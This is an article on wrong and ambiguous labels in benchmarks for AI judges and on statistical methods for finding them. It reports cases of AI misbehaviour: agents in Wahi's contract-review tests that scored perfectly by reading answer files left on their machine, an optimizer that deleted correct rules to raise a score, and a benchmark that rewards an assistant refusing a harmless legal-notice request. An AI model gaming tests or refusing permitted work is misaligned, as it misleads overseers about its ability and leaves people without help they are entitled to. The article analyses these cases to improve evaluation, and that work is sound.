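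Land and Bikel call this pair mislabeled because the key is wrong. But the pair is ambiguous if the criterion is factual correctness, because a reviewer can't defend either response. Both are wrong, so flipping the label would still reward a wrong answer.

The problem came from SciBench, a collection of college science problems, where its answer was correct. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) combined questions from SciBench, two other sources and MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects. To make guessing harder, they had GPT-4-Turbo expand the options from four to ten. During the conversion, the key became option B, 198.7 m, although the correct value was option F. Tan and colleagues then included the question and its wrong key in JudgeBench.

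The expansion differently damaged another JudgeBench question, about the most common way for a virus to kill a cell. In MMLU the key was "Induces apoptosis via caspases", meaning the virus triggers the cell's self-destruct program. An option added later, "Causes the cell to explode through rapid replication", describes lysis, which textbooks cite just as often. The chosen response picks apoptosis and the rejected one picks lysis, and a reviewer who knows the subject will see that both are defensible.

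More options mean more chances of this kind of accident. If each generated option had a 2% chance of being defensible, six of them would give a question an 11% chance of acquiring a second right answer. Wang and colleagues knew about the risk and had experts review the questions. The experts found these problems, by source:

| Problem | MMLU | STEM Website | SciBench | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
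| Wrong answer in the key | 350 | 483 | 11 | 0 |
| Correct option marked as wrong | 1,953 | 293 | 15 | 5 |
| Unusable question | 385 | 862 | 15 | 1 |

Most of the 2,266 correct options marked as wrong were generated options. To find them, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro reassess every option, then gave the experts the ones it flagged as possibly correct. If Gemini misclassified a defensible option as wrong, the experts were not asked to look at it again, which may be why the lysis option was missed.

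JudgeBench's selection then favored questions like this. Tan and colleagues drew 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro and found 347 on which only some of GPT-4o's responses matched the answer key. All 154 knowledge pairs come from those 347. A model's answers may vary because a question is difficult or because two of the options are right.

Questions with a wrong key get through less easily. If GPT-4o had reliably worked out 209.1 m, none of its responses would have matched the key, and the hawk problem would have dropped out. It stayed in because at least one response gave the key's answer, 198.7 m, by something close to guesswork.

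Sometimes the answer key depends on a source that the question doesn't name. One JudgeBench question is about picking opinion leaders for a public relations campaign. It names four qualities (reputation, impact, familiarity with the subject, and ability to reach people) and asks which is missing from a list of things to look for. Presumably some textbook listed three of the four. Both responses find all four important and guess, and the chosen one happens to match the key. A reviewer will notice that knowledge of public relations can't settle the answer without that textbook.

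This virus question came unchanged from the Virology section of MMLU, which itself has many errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-annotate 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and released the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In Virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors, including one whose answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

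The annotators checked, in order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option matched the key. These checks give five types of error: an unclear question, unclear options, no correct option, several correct options, and a wrong key. Changing the key can fix only the last. Where possible, Gema and colleagues also went back to the original source. Some chemistry questions, for example, had run over several lines, and a parsing program had turned the end of the question into option A and lost option D.

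MMLU-Redux would not have caught either of the first two JudgeBench errors. The hawk problem was never in MMLU, and the virus question had a usable key in MMLU, before someone added a competing option. A reviewer who suspects a copied key therefore has to check what changed in every dataset the question has passed through.

### Checkers that misjudge a response

Even with a sound key, a program still has to find the answer in the response and compare it with the key. In one JudgeBench puzzle, two solid equilateral triangles lie side by side with one edge touching, and a single straight cut runs between their far corners. The puzzle asks how many pieces result, and both responses give the correct answer, 4. The rejected response explains clearly that the cut divides each triangle in two, while the chosen one first argues that the cut splits neither triangle and then counts both as split.

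The prompt asked for the final answer in bold, and the chosen response ends with "bold 4" in bold type. According to Land and Bikel, the original puzzle set's checker accepts both responses, but GPT-4o-mini, JudgeBench's second checker, mistook the word "bold" for the answer. Under Tan and colleagues' rule, that disagreement should have removed the response. The explanation also doesn't account for why this response was the chosen one, since a checker that marked it wrong should have made it the rejected one. Whatever the cause, a reviewer can spot the problem just by comparing the two final answers.

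Formatting rules can give two correct responses different labels even when nothing is misread. In one JudgeBench mathematics pair, both responses correctly arrive at a sum of 14, which is option E. The prompt also asks for the option's letter five times in a row, but the chosen response ends with the number and no letter, and the rejected one writes eight Es. The label therefore reflects only how a program treated two formatting mistakes.

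For code, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. One RM-Bench prompt asks for a JavaScript function that counts the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same in both directions) from 1 to n and returns both counts. The chosen function ends with `return (evenCount, oddCount);`. In Python this would return both counts, but in JavaScript the comma discards the first, so for n = 3 the function returns 2 instead of [1, 2]. The tests missed this, so the label favors the broken function over the rejected one, which returns a proper array. A reviewer can see the difference by running both functions once.

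A program can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the program itself. In one JudgeBench coding pair, the rejected solution crashed because it imported a Python library that wasn't installed where the tests ran. The chosen solution ran, but Land and Bikel consider its method too slow for the largest inputs the problem allows. The pair is ambiguous because the criterion didn't limit solutions to the standard library. With that rule, the label would be easy to defend. An import error in the test log is a sign of this kind of ambiguity.

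Asking a model for a second opinion doesn't always help, and a person counting by hand can do better. A RewardBench 2 prompt requires at least ten one-word palindromes of five letters or more. By Land and Bikel's count, the chosen response has seven valid ones and the best rejected response has eight, so none of the four responses meets the requirement. The chosen response also includes "Deed", which is too short, and "Rottor", which is a misspelling. GPT-5.4, which Land and Bikel used for provisional verdicts, still agreed with the label, apparently because it relied on other models' miscounts.

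### Rules that reward something other than the better response

Some labels follow the builder's rule exactly, but the rule itself is flawed. For RM-Bench's chat pairs, Liu and colleagues had annotators confirm that the chosen response was factually correct and that the rejected one contained a planted error. GPT-4o then wrote plainer and shorter versions of both, and these versions kept the original labels. The shortened chosen responses average 40 tokens, compared with 489 for the fully formatted rejected ones. The human checks that Liu and colleagues describe took place before the shortening.

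This works for questions like their own example, "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?", because one sentence can answer them. It fails when the user wants something written out in full. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The chosen response is one sentence telling the reader to implement such a program, while the rejected response contains working Python code. In another pair, the user wants a podcast script, and the chosen response describes in one sentence what the script should cover.

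A judge that prefers the working code fails the pair, and its failure looks like a bias toward long answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) interprets RM-Bench scores in the usual way, taking good results on the easy comparisons and bad results on the hard ones as a sign that a reward model relies on length or formatting. That may well be true of many reward models, but on pairs like these, the judge may have preferred the response because it did the task.

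RM-Bench's design also multiplies any error in the original pair, because three versions of each response make nine comparisons. In one pair, the user asks for a program in the Shakespeare Programming Language, in which code reads like the script of a play. The chosen response is written in Brainfuck, a different joke language made entirely of punctuation marks, while the rejected one is written as a play, so a reader can spot the mistake without understanding either program. Land and Bikel found that errors of this sort recurred across the versions of a pair.

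For each of LLMBar's "Neighbor" pairs, Zeng and colleagues took a response to a closely related instruction and used it as the rejected one, on the assumption that it would be worse. In one pair, the user asks why their 3D prints keep coming loose from the printing surface and how to fix it. The chosen response blames a surface that isn't smooth enough and a temperature that isn't optimized, and recommends a smooth surface and an optimized temperature. The rejected response, probably written for a question about warping, suggests a glue stick, a hotter printing bed, slower printing and a wider base layer. Warping is one of the main reasons prints come loose, so this advice answers the question much better.

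Zeng and colleagues reviewed these pairs by hand, so a reviewer must have let this one pass. Perhaps the reviewer thought warping was a separate problem. A reviewer who didn't know which instruction each response was written for would probably choose the rejected response.

RewardBench took some of its labels from other evaluations. In its harder MT-Bench pairs, GPT-4 had scored the chosen response 7 or 8 out of 10 and the rejected response 5 or 6. The pair on Japanese business etiquette is one of these, and its longer response falsely claims that women are expected to lead meetings. The claim is item 7 in a list of 13, so a reviewer has to read well into the response to find it.

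Some of RewardBench's labels for ordinary chat are based on which model wrote the response. The builders took two models with very different win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday prompts, and marked the more successful model's response as chosen. One prompt asks the model to play a climber at the summit of Everest and describe the climber's emotions. The chosen response begins by explaining that an AI has no emotions, while the rejected one plays the climber. The builders checked the rankings by hand, but according to Land and Bikel they had no separate standard for what a good response should contain.

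A reviewer of someone else's dataset may have no way to tell a model's labels from an expert's unless the builder recorded where each one came from. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) discloses that senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories in a test set for judges of code quality, and that a model tuned to match their scores labeled the other 39.

Safety benchmarks often use refusal as a proxy for safety. In one RewardBench pair, the user asks for help with a legal notice to a neighbor about a shared fence. The chosen response refuses, while the rejected one offers to draft the notice and recommends consulting a lawyer, which is about what a sensible assistant should do. Preferring the refusal makes sense only for harmful requests, and a reviewer can see from the prompt alone that this one is harmless.

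### Pairs that never had a single winner

In other cases, neither response is better. The prompt for one RM-Bench pair asks for a Rust function that returns the length of a string, and both responses contain the same working line of code. They differ only in the explanation and in whether they include a short program demonstrating the function. Since the labels for code come from unit tests, one version presumably failed them. The extra program may have interfered with the test, though Land and Bikel don't establish the cause.

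A planted error may also be too slight to make a response worse. In one pair, the user wants a recipe for opor ayam, an Indonesian chicken dish. The planted error in the rejected response is the word "soup" instead of "curry", a small slip at most. That response has the more authentic spice paste and a complete recipe, while the chosen one uses curry-powder spices and breaks off partway. In another pair, the responses describe a sorting algorithm in nearly identical sentences, with the data merged by "a merge sort-like approach" in the chosen response and "a divide-and-conquer approach" in the rejected one. Merge sort is a divide-and-conquer method, so the rejected description is also correct.

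Other questions have an answer only after someone settles on a convention. A JudgeBench pair asks for the geometric mean of 8 and −10, that is, the square root of their product, −80. The chosen response allows complex numbers and gives 4i√5. The rejected one stays with the real numbers, where negative numbers have no square root, and answers that the mean is undefined. Both calculations are correct. The question doesn't specify a number system, and the key simply adopts one of the two conventions. (A mathematician might add that people normally define the geometric mean only for positive numbers, which if anything favors the rejected response.)

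Two parts of the criterion can also conflict. In one RewardBench 2 example, a user asks whether brain MRI scans ever involve dyes. The chosen response keeps to the brain but wrongly includes two scanning methods that don't need an injected contrast agent. A rejected response is medically accurate but also discusses the liver and lymph nodes. The label is correct by the standard of its section, which tests whether responses stay on topic. But a judge given a general instruction to pick the better response could reasonably put accuracy first.

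In matters of taste, no convention settles which response is better. In one LLMBar pair, the instruction is to write a slogan for an environmental charity. The chosen response is "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time", and the rejected one is a more flowery line about preserving nature's symphony. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* uses "rating indeterminacy" for items like these, where the criterion has several valid interpretations and more than one rating is reasonable.

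### Faults in data handling

Sometimes people label the data correctly and a program then corrupts their labels. Wahi ran automated systems that repeatedly rewrite an AI agent's instructions to improve its score, mostly on contract review. Human reviewers had marked whether each clause broke the rules and added written comments. The program that imported their decisions labeled a clause as compliant whenever its record lacked a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. These tests didn't use pairs of responses, but the same fault can easily occur in a judge benchmark.

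One agreement lacked legally required tax clauses, and the agent correctly reported this. Because the imported label marked the agreement as compliant, the agent lost the point. The optimizing program then treated the correct report as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made the agent worse at the job.

A reviewer could find this fault by reading the comments alongside the labels, since the two contradict each other. The errors also all go in the same direction because the program's only default was "compliant". Random slips by labelers would go in both directions.

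Another of Wahi's tests had a case that no honest agent could pass, because its author had mistakenly written a gold answer that required the agent to report a period in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. The mistake turned out to be useful when some runs scored 47 out of 47, since those agents must have got that answer from somewhere other than the contract. They had found files with the expected answers on the computer where they were running. Without access to those files, the same agent scored 68.1%.

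Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases, so that a perfect score is a sign that the agent has seen the answers. A benchmark builder who does the same would have to leave those cases out of the reported score.

Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a fault that ruined every item from one source. Ballı asked the model DeepSeek to write a correct and a false answer about each of several hundred Turkish texts, for three judges to tell apart. The code limited both the judges and the writer to five tokens, which is enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B" but too short for a written answer.

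The false answers averaged 2.1 words, and the supposedly correct ones were just as short. Of the false answers, 81.0% were the beginning of a conversational phrase such as "of course", and 6.8% were other fragments. The remaining 12.2% were identical to the correct answer, so any judge could only guess between the two.

The five-token limit on DeepSeek's answers produced scores that looked like a real finding. One judge, GLM, had a selection accuracy of about 64% on the Turkish items and 96% on an English benchmark, and the gap remained when Ballı increased the sample from 50 items to 500. GLM's accuracy rose to 100% when Gemini wrote the answers, because those came through a different part of the code that didn't have the limit. From the scores alone, the rise seemed to show that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing in particular. Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers. With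 a limit of 300 tokens, GLM scored 100% on DeepSeek's answers too.

Ballı describes the broader problem using the software-testing term "test oracle", a mechanism for deciding whether a program's output is correct. Many programs have no oracle that is easy to apply. If a builder makes a false answer by changing a number in a correct one, a program can easily confirm that the two texts differ. In a trial with 50 sentences, this check caught all 20 that a deliberately introduced fault had left unchanged. Ballı argues that if a model writes the false answer freely, no mechanical check can establish that the answer is sound, so someone has to read it.

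That is right in general, but simple checks would have exposed this fault. Comparing the two answers in each pair would have found the identical ones, and counting words would have flagged the rest as suspect. Ballı's protocol now includes both checks, but they can't confirm that a fluent, full-length answer is false.

The protocol therefore also asks for someone to read 15 to 20 items from every combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any results. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number n that someone must read to see at least one faulty item with probability C is

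n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, a reader needs to check 13 items when 30% are faulty and 44 when 10% are. Reading a sample of 20 will therefore expose a broken pipeline, but it is much less likely to reveal the scattered bad labels that remain in a working one. If 5% of the pairs are bad, someone who reads 20 will miss every bad pair more than a third of the time, and would have to read 90 for a 99% chance of seeing one.

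## Finding suspect pairs from the pattern of judges' answers

Few maintainers can read every pair in a large benchmark, but they can use the judges' answers to choose which pairs to read first. Strong judges are more likely than weak ones to see which response is really better, so they tend to lose the point more often when the label is wrong.

The raw material is the response matrix, a table with a row for each judge and a column for each pair. A cell holds 1 if the judge's pick matched the gold label and 0 if it didn't. Anyone who has run several judges on a benchmark and kept their individual verdicts already has one. Suppose a matrix covers ten judges, and their overall scores divide them into five weaker and five stronger ones. Five of its pairs might look like this:

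| Pair | Weaker judges matching the label | Stronger judges matching the label | First guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Valid and hard |
| Q | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Suspect label |
| R | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Unclear |
| S | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Unclear |
| T | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Unclear |

Pair P looks like a hard pair because something in it misleads the weaker judges, while most of the stronger ones answer correctly. On pair Q, the judges that do better on the other pairs do worse than the rest. A wrong label would produce this pattern, so Q is the pair to read first.

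Flat patterns like R and S can have several causes. The pair may be ambiguous, since ability doesn't help a judge match an arbitrary label. The pair may also be valid but too difficult for the whole panel. With only ten judges, the pattern could also be due to chance.

When all the judges fail, as on pair T, a statistical method has no differences between judges to analyze. Both Land and Bikel and Tang and colleagues remove such items before fitting their models, but reading them can still be worthwhile. Land and Bikel read the 27 items on which every chat model in their panel contradicted the label. They judged 22 to be mislabeled and 5 subjective, and found no sound hard items. However, 15 of the 22 came from RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons, where shortening had often ruined the chosen response, so results may differ on other benchmarks.

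When many people label each item, a unanimous failure by the judges is less likely to come from a wrong label. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine judges on 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer from 100 people set each label. All nine judges got the same 51 items wrong. One labeler's mistake can't explain those failures, though some of the items may be ambiguous. About half of the wrong verdicts on those items were "contradiction", which is the right answer for only 16.5% of the whole set, and this suggests that the judges share a bias toward that answer.

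### Counting disagreement and correlating it with strength

The simplest signal is the number of top judges, say the best ten, that contradict the label. Leaving out the weaker judges helps because their failures mostly reflect how hard a pair is. But without them, Q and S look the same, because four of the five stronger judges fail on both and only the weaker judges' answers differ.

Item-total correlation uses the whole panel. For each pair, it correlates the judges' 1s and 0s with their total scores on the benchmark. If we treat the two groups in the example as two levels of strength, the correlation is +0.6 for pair P, −0.6 for pair Q, zero for R and S, and undefined for T.

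Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, derive the reason it should be positive from something most benchmark users already assume, namely that a model's total score captures everything the benchmark reveals about its ability. If that is true, and if answers to different items are unrelated once ability is fixed, then the Rasch model must hold. In this model, the probability that judge m matches the label on pair i is

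P = σ(θₘ − bᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θₘ is the judge's ability and bᵢ is the pair's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Since P rises with θₘ on every pair, a judge that matches the label on one pair is more likely to match it on any other. In symbols, let Xᵢ be the 1 or 0 for pair i and S the total score. Then

Cov(Xᵢ, S) = Var(Xᵢ) + Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Xₖ), summed over all other pairs k.

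None of the covariances in the sum can be negative, because two quantities that both rise with ability can't move in opposite directions on average. The variance is positive unless the outcome is certain. The item-total correlation is therefore positive on every valid pair, so a clearly negative correlation means some assumption has failed for that pair. A wrong label is one possible cause.

The variance term appears because the total score includes the pair itself, which slightly raises the correlation. On a small benchmark, it is better to correlate each pair with the score on the remaining pairs.

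A valid pair can still have a negative correlation if the benchmark measures more than one ability. Truong and colleagues show that two items can correlate negatively when they require very different mixtures of skills. For example, a judge that is excellent at mathematics may be unusually poor at deciding when a refusal is appropriate. Calculating the correlation separately for each section of the benchmark reduces the problem.

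The judges' total scores also depend on the labels being checked. If more than half of the labels in a hard subset are wrong, the factor 1 − 2e that scales the gaps between judges' scores is negative, so better judges get lower scores and the method flags the correct labels. Measuring the judges' strength on other material is therefore safer for a heavily filtered subset.

In their main test, Truong and colleagues used a measure closely related to item-total correlation. They estimated a tetrachoric correlation between every two items, which treats each right or wrong answer as a continuous quantity cut off at a threshold, and ranked each item by its average correlation with all the others. They applied this to nine benchmarks of ordinary questions, in subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and Thai exams, and had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious items in each. On the benchmark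 where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had a real flaw. The rate was lower on the other benchmarks. The flaws included ambiguous questions and grading faults as well as wrong answer keys.

One of those items shows how a fault can reward weaker models. The prompt, written in slang, asks for a character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. The item was meant to test whether models avoid a negative stereotype, but models that misunderstood the word and wrote about actual birds scored better.

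Truong and colleagues tested three signals on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which an earlier team had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. Each signal flagged different questions, and none found all the invalid ones. All three did better than looking for questions that models answer inconsistently. The expert reviewer also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier team had missed.

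### Bradley-Terry difficulty

Tang and colleagues rate judges and test pairs on one scale, as if each judgment were a match between the two. The judge wins if it gets the pair right, and the pair wins otherwise. In the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies many chatbot leaderboards, a judge of strength sₘ beats a pair of strength sᵢ with probability

P = sₘ / (sₘ + sᵢ).

The strengths are the positive numbers that make the observed results most probable. Tang and colleagues convert them to Elo points, the scale used in chess, by multiplying their base-10 logarithms by 400. A judge rated 400 points above a pair has ten-to-one odds, or about a 91% chance, of getting it right. A pair's rating is its difficulty for this panel, so it has to be recalculated whenever the panel changes.

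RankJudge labeled a random sample of 120 of the 703 pairs that had divided the judges and found 17 with noisy or ambiguous labels, concentrated among the most difficult pairs. A pair counted as "noisy" if the new label differed from the recorded winner, turn or type of flaw, and as "ambiguous" if the flaw could belong to more than one type. The recorded winner may therefore have been right in many of the 17. After removing them, the team dropped the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs (34 pairs).

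They also trained a small model separately on each of three bands of difficulty. The version trained on the easiest pairs scored more than twice as high on held-out clean pairs as the one trained on the hardest. Bad labels in the hardest band would explain the gap, but so would a small model's inability to learn much from very hard pairs that are correctly labeled.

A difficulty score can't separate those explanations, because it doesn't reflect which judges failed. If sₘ = exp(θₘ) and sᵢ = exp(bᵢ), the Bradley-Terry formula becomes σ(θₘ − bᵢ), which is the Rasch model again. This model assumes that stronger judges do better on every pair, and when every judge has answered every pair, it ranks the pairs only by their number of failures. Pairs P and Q in the example get the same difficulty because each has five failures, although one is probably a good test and the other probably has a wrong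 label.

Dropping the hardest pairs without review therefore also removes good ones. In RankJudge, dropping the hardest 5% barely changed the ranking of judges (the rankings with and without those pairs had a correlation of at least 0.997). It would matter more to someone studying what the best judges still get wrong.

### A model in which the curve can fall

To use the information about who failed, we need a model that lets the probability of matching the label go down as judges get stronger. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analyzing exams, has one. Land and Bikel use its four-parameter form:

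P(yᵢₘ = 1) = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- yᵢₘ is the cell of the response matrix for pair i and judge m: 1 for a match with the label, 0 for a failure.
- θₘ is the ability of judge m, estimated from its answers to many items.
- bᵢ is the difficulty of the pair, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- aᵢ is the discrimination, a positive number that sets how steeply the curve changes around bᵢ.
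- cᵢ is the probability that a very weak judge matches the label. Guessing between two responses gives 0.5, but cᵢ can be lower if something about the rejected response attracts weak judges.
- dᵢ is the probability that an arbitrarily strong judge matches the label. Land and Bikel call it the ceiling.
- σ is the same function as in the Rasch model, which is the special case with a = 1, c = 0 and d = 1.

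A valid hard pair might have c = 0.5, d = 1, a = 2 and b = 1. A weak judge with ability −1 then matches the label 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, while judges with abilities 1 and 2 match it 75% and 94% of the time. If the label is wrong, d might be 0.05 instead. Because d is then below c, the match rate falls as ability rises, from about half for the weak judge to 10% for the judge with ability 2.

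A low ceiling can also mean that the pair is ambiguous or that even the best judges in the panel can't solve it.

### Fitting the model in two stages

Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, on 20,986 items. The items came from four judge benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) and three sets of multiple-choice questions. They left out near-duplicate models, whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another model's. They also removed 137 items where the most common answer was invalid or tied, and 1,685 where all the chat models gave the same answer, which was usually correct. That left 19,164 items.

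The fit has two stages because estimating every parameter at once would involve about 80,000 unknowns, and the search could easily get stuck on poor values. Fitting everything at once would also let mislabeled items influence the ability scale used to detect them.

In the first stage, Land and Bikel estimate only the judges' abilities, using items that behave normally. These are the 16,300 items where answering correctly correlates above 0.2 with a model's accuracy on the rest of the subset. Land and Bikel set c to the chance level (1/2 or 1/4, depending on the number of options) and d to 1, and fit a single steepness for each subset. Adding the same constant to every θ and b would not change the formula's result, so a penalty keeps the mean of the abilities near 0 and their standard deviation near 1.

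In the second stage, they hold the abilities fixed and fit a, b, c and d for each of the 19,164 items separately, including those the first stage left out. Each fit has only four unknowns, and the fits can run in parallel.

The fitted ceiling is of limited use for ranking the items because it was above 0.999 for 12,357 items and below 0.001 for 151, which leaves little basis for ordering the items within either group. Some fits were also still wrong. For example, a mislabeled RewardBench 2 item got a ceiling of 0.73, although stronger models were clearly less likely to match its label.

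### The forced-ceiling score

Land and Bikel's solution is to fit each item twice more with the ceiling fixed at one extreme or the other. Setting d = 1 gives

P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b)),

which rises from c toward 1 as ability increases. Setting d = 0 gives

P = c (1 − σ(a(θ − b))),

which falls from c toward 0. The parameters a, b and c are free to take their best values in each case. The average log-likelihood measures how well a curve fits the answers of the M judges:

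ℓᵢ = (1/M) Σₘ [yᵢₘ ln Pᵢₘ + (1 − yᵢₘ) ln(1 − Pᵢₘ)].

It is zero for a perfect prediction and more negative for worse ones. The score is the difference between the two fits:

Δℓᵢ = ℓᵢ(d = 0) − ℓᵢ(d = 1).

A positive score means that the falling curve explains the answers better, so the pair goes on the list for review.

We can work this out by hand for pair Q, where the weaker judges match the label four times in five and the stronger ones once in five. The best falling curve gives the weaker judges a probability of 0.8 and the stronger ones 0.2. (With abilities of −1 and +1, the values c = 1, b = 0 and a = ln 4 produce exactly that.) In each group, four of the five judges do what the curve considers 80% likely and one does what it considers 20% likely, so the average log-likelihood is

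0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500.

A curve that can't fall can't fit this pattern. Its best fit is flat at the overall rate of 0.5, which gives ln 0.5 = −0.693. The score is −0.500 − (−0.693) = +0.193. For pair P, the two curves' values are swapped, so the score is −0.193.

For any flat pattern, both curves can flatten out at the right level and fit equally well, so the score is zero. The signals compare as follows:

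| Pair | Stronger judges failing | Correlation with strength | All judges failing | Δℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 of 5 | +0.6 | 5 of 10 | −0.193 |
| Q | 4 of 5 | −0.6 | 5 of 10 | +0.193 |
| R | 2 of 5 | 0 | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| S | 4 of 5 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 0 |
| T | 5 of 5 | undefined | 10 of 10 | 0 |

Pairs S and T show a weakness of Δℓ. If a label is so obviously wrong that even weak judges notice, weak and strong judges alike nearly all fail the pair, so the score stays near zero. Counting how many top judges disagree with the label would catch both pairs. Including some very weak models in the panel makes a near-zero score less likely, because they will match even an absurd label about half the time.

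The example is also too small to trust. The ten judges' answers to pair Q are about seven times as probable under the falling curve as under the flat one (e^(10 × 0.193)), which is modest evidence. If every judge guessed on 1,000 pairs, about 35 pairs would look at least as suspicious as Q, with four or more matches among the weaker judges and at most one among the stronger.

### How well the flags hold up

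To measure precision, the share of flagged items that really are bad, Land and Bikel needed a verdict on each item. They got these from GPT-5.4, which read the item along with up to three strong models' arguments for the label and up to three against it. These are the shares of mislabeled items at the top of each ranking, leaving out the subjective ones:

| Ranking by | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
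| Δℓ | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Disagreement among the ten strongest models | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Classifier trained on the fitted a, b, c and d | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| Low correlation with accuracy on the rest of the subset | 98.0% | 88.0% |
| Low fitted ceiling d | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| Disagreement among all models | 80.0% | 73.5% |

Δℓ performs better than the other methods, including a classifier that had seen some of GPT-5.4's verdicts during training, but it beats the top-ten count by only seven items in 200. Most of the useful information is evidently in the strongest models' answers, so someone without time to fit an item response model can get most of the benefit from the top-ten count.

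The table omits subjective items, but a reviewer working through the list will see them, and they tend to come further down. Of the 874 items with a positive score, GPT-5.4 classified 81% as either mislabeled or subjective. In the top half of the list, the rate was 92.7%.

Of the about 18,300 items that weren't flagged, 3% were mislabeled or subjective. That is roughly 550 bad items, compared with about 710 among the flagged ones. By these verdicts, only a little over half of the bad items were flagged, so a benchmark would still contain many of them after a review of every flagged item.

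Precision also depends on the size of the panel. Land and Bikel repeated the whole procedure with fewer models, keeping the range from weak to strong the same:

| Precision in the top 100 | 114 models | 57 models | 29 models | 15 models | 7 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δℓ | 98.0% | 97.0% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 71.0% |
| Top-ten disagreement | 89.0% | 88.0% | 86.2% | 84.7% | 75.0% |

With 15 models the elaborate method has no real advantage, and with seven, where the top-ten count covers every model, it does slightly worse. A panel of seven strong judges would probably do even worse, because the method relies on a spread of ability. Old and weak models that nobody would use as judges anymore are useful here because they widen that spread.

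Truong and colleagues found the same trend on GSM8K, where precision in the top 50 rose with the number of models and the variety of their organizations, sizes and release dates. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations and repeating the tests every quarter. That is a lot for the builder of a new judge benchmark, who may have tested ten or twenty judges (RankJudge had 21).

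### A model graded the detector

The 95% precision figure comes from GPT-5.4's grading of the flags. The method flags items where strong models reject the label, and GPT-5.4 is itself a strong model, so it is likely to reject those labels too. If strong models share an error, it will affect both the detector and the grader, and the measured precision will be too high.

Land and Bikel tested for the most direct form of this problem by removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114. The ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.999), and precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out biases the whole panel shares.

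They also read every item with a score above 0.05 themselves, except those from GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many failures accurately but sometimes endorsed a label because of the arguments for it, when "subjective" would have been fairer. Such mistakes would make the flags look worse than they are, at least when subjective items count as successes. The published percentages are still based on the model's verdicts.

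The human reviews in *Fantastic Bugs* avoid this circularity. For example, licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, and a native speaker checked the Thai ones. Their results are good evidence that the general approach detects more than agreement among strong models. However, the 84% is the best result from nine benchmarks, none of which tests judges.

### When strong judges fall into the same trap

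All of these correlations and curves assume that a stronger judge is more likely to match a correct label. This assumption can fail when a question contains a trap that only a fairly capable model can fall into, because finding the wrong answer convincing takes some knowledge.

Land and Bikel tested this on GPQA Diamond, where two experts had agreed with the answer key on each question. They therefore assumed that all the labels were right and counted how many questions were flagged anyway. Of the 165 questions in the fit, six had a positive score, and one of them was among the 200 most suspicious items overall. On these questions, the weaker models answered almost at random, while the stronger ones converged on the same plausible alternative.

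Suppose the weaker half of the judges guess on a two-response pair and match the label 50% of the time, while the stronger half prefer a well-disguised wrong answer and match it 20% of the time. The falling curve gives an average log-likelihood of −0.597 and the flat one gives −0.647, so the score is +0.05. A mislabeled pair with the same match rates would get the same score. Adding more judges would make us more certain that the curve falls, but wouldn't help us determine why it falls.

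Six in 165 is a low rate, and some of the six may not be false alarms, since nobody re-examined their answer keys for this study. Of the two with the highest scores, one is about which step should come before a computer search for drug candidates, and the other is about which errors in genomics most often cause wrong results that are hard to spot. Both sound like questions of professional judgment, on which two experts might agree and a third might not.

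The rate could also be much higher on a hard subset that builders filtered with judges, such as the adversarial part of LLMBar. A pair that passes such a filter may well fool related judges for the same reason, and a detector that relies on those judges' disagreement with the label will then flag the hard pairs the benchmark was built to provide.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

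The fitted model treats the judges' answers as independent once their abilities and the item's parameters are known, although judges often share mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* puts a number on this with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about as much as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. For nine judges from seven model families, the average correlation was 0.391 on one set of sentence comparisons, so n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. On a sample of 1,000 RewardBench pairs the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99 judges. More judges of the same kind can't help much, since n never exceeds 1/φ, which is about 2.6 in the first case. Having the judges reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

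When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

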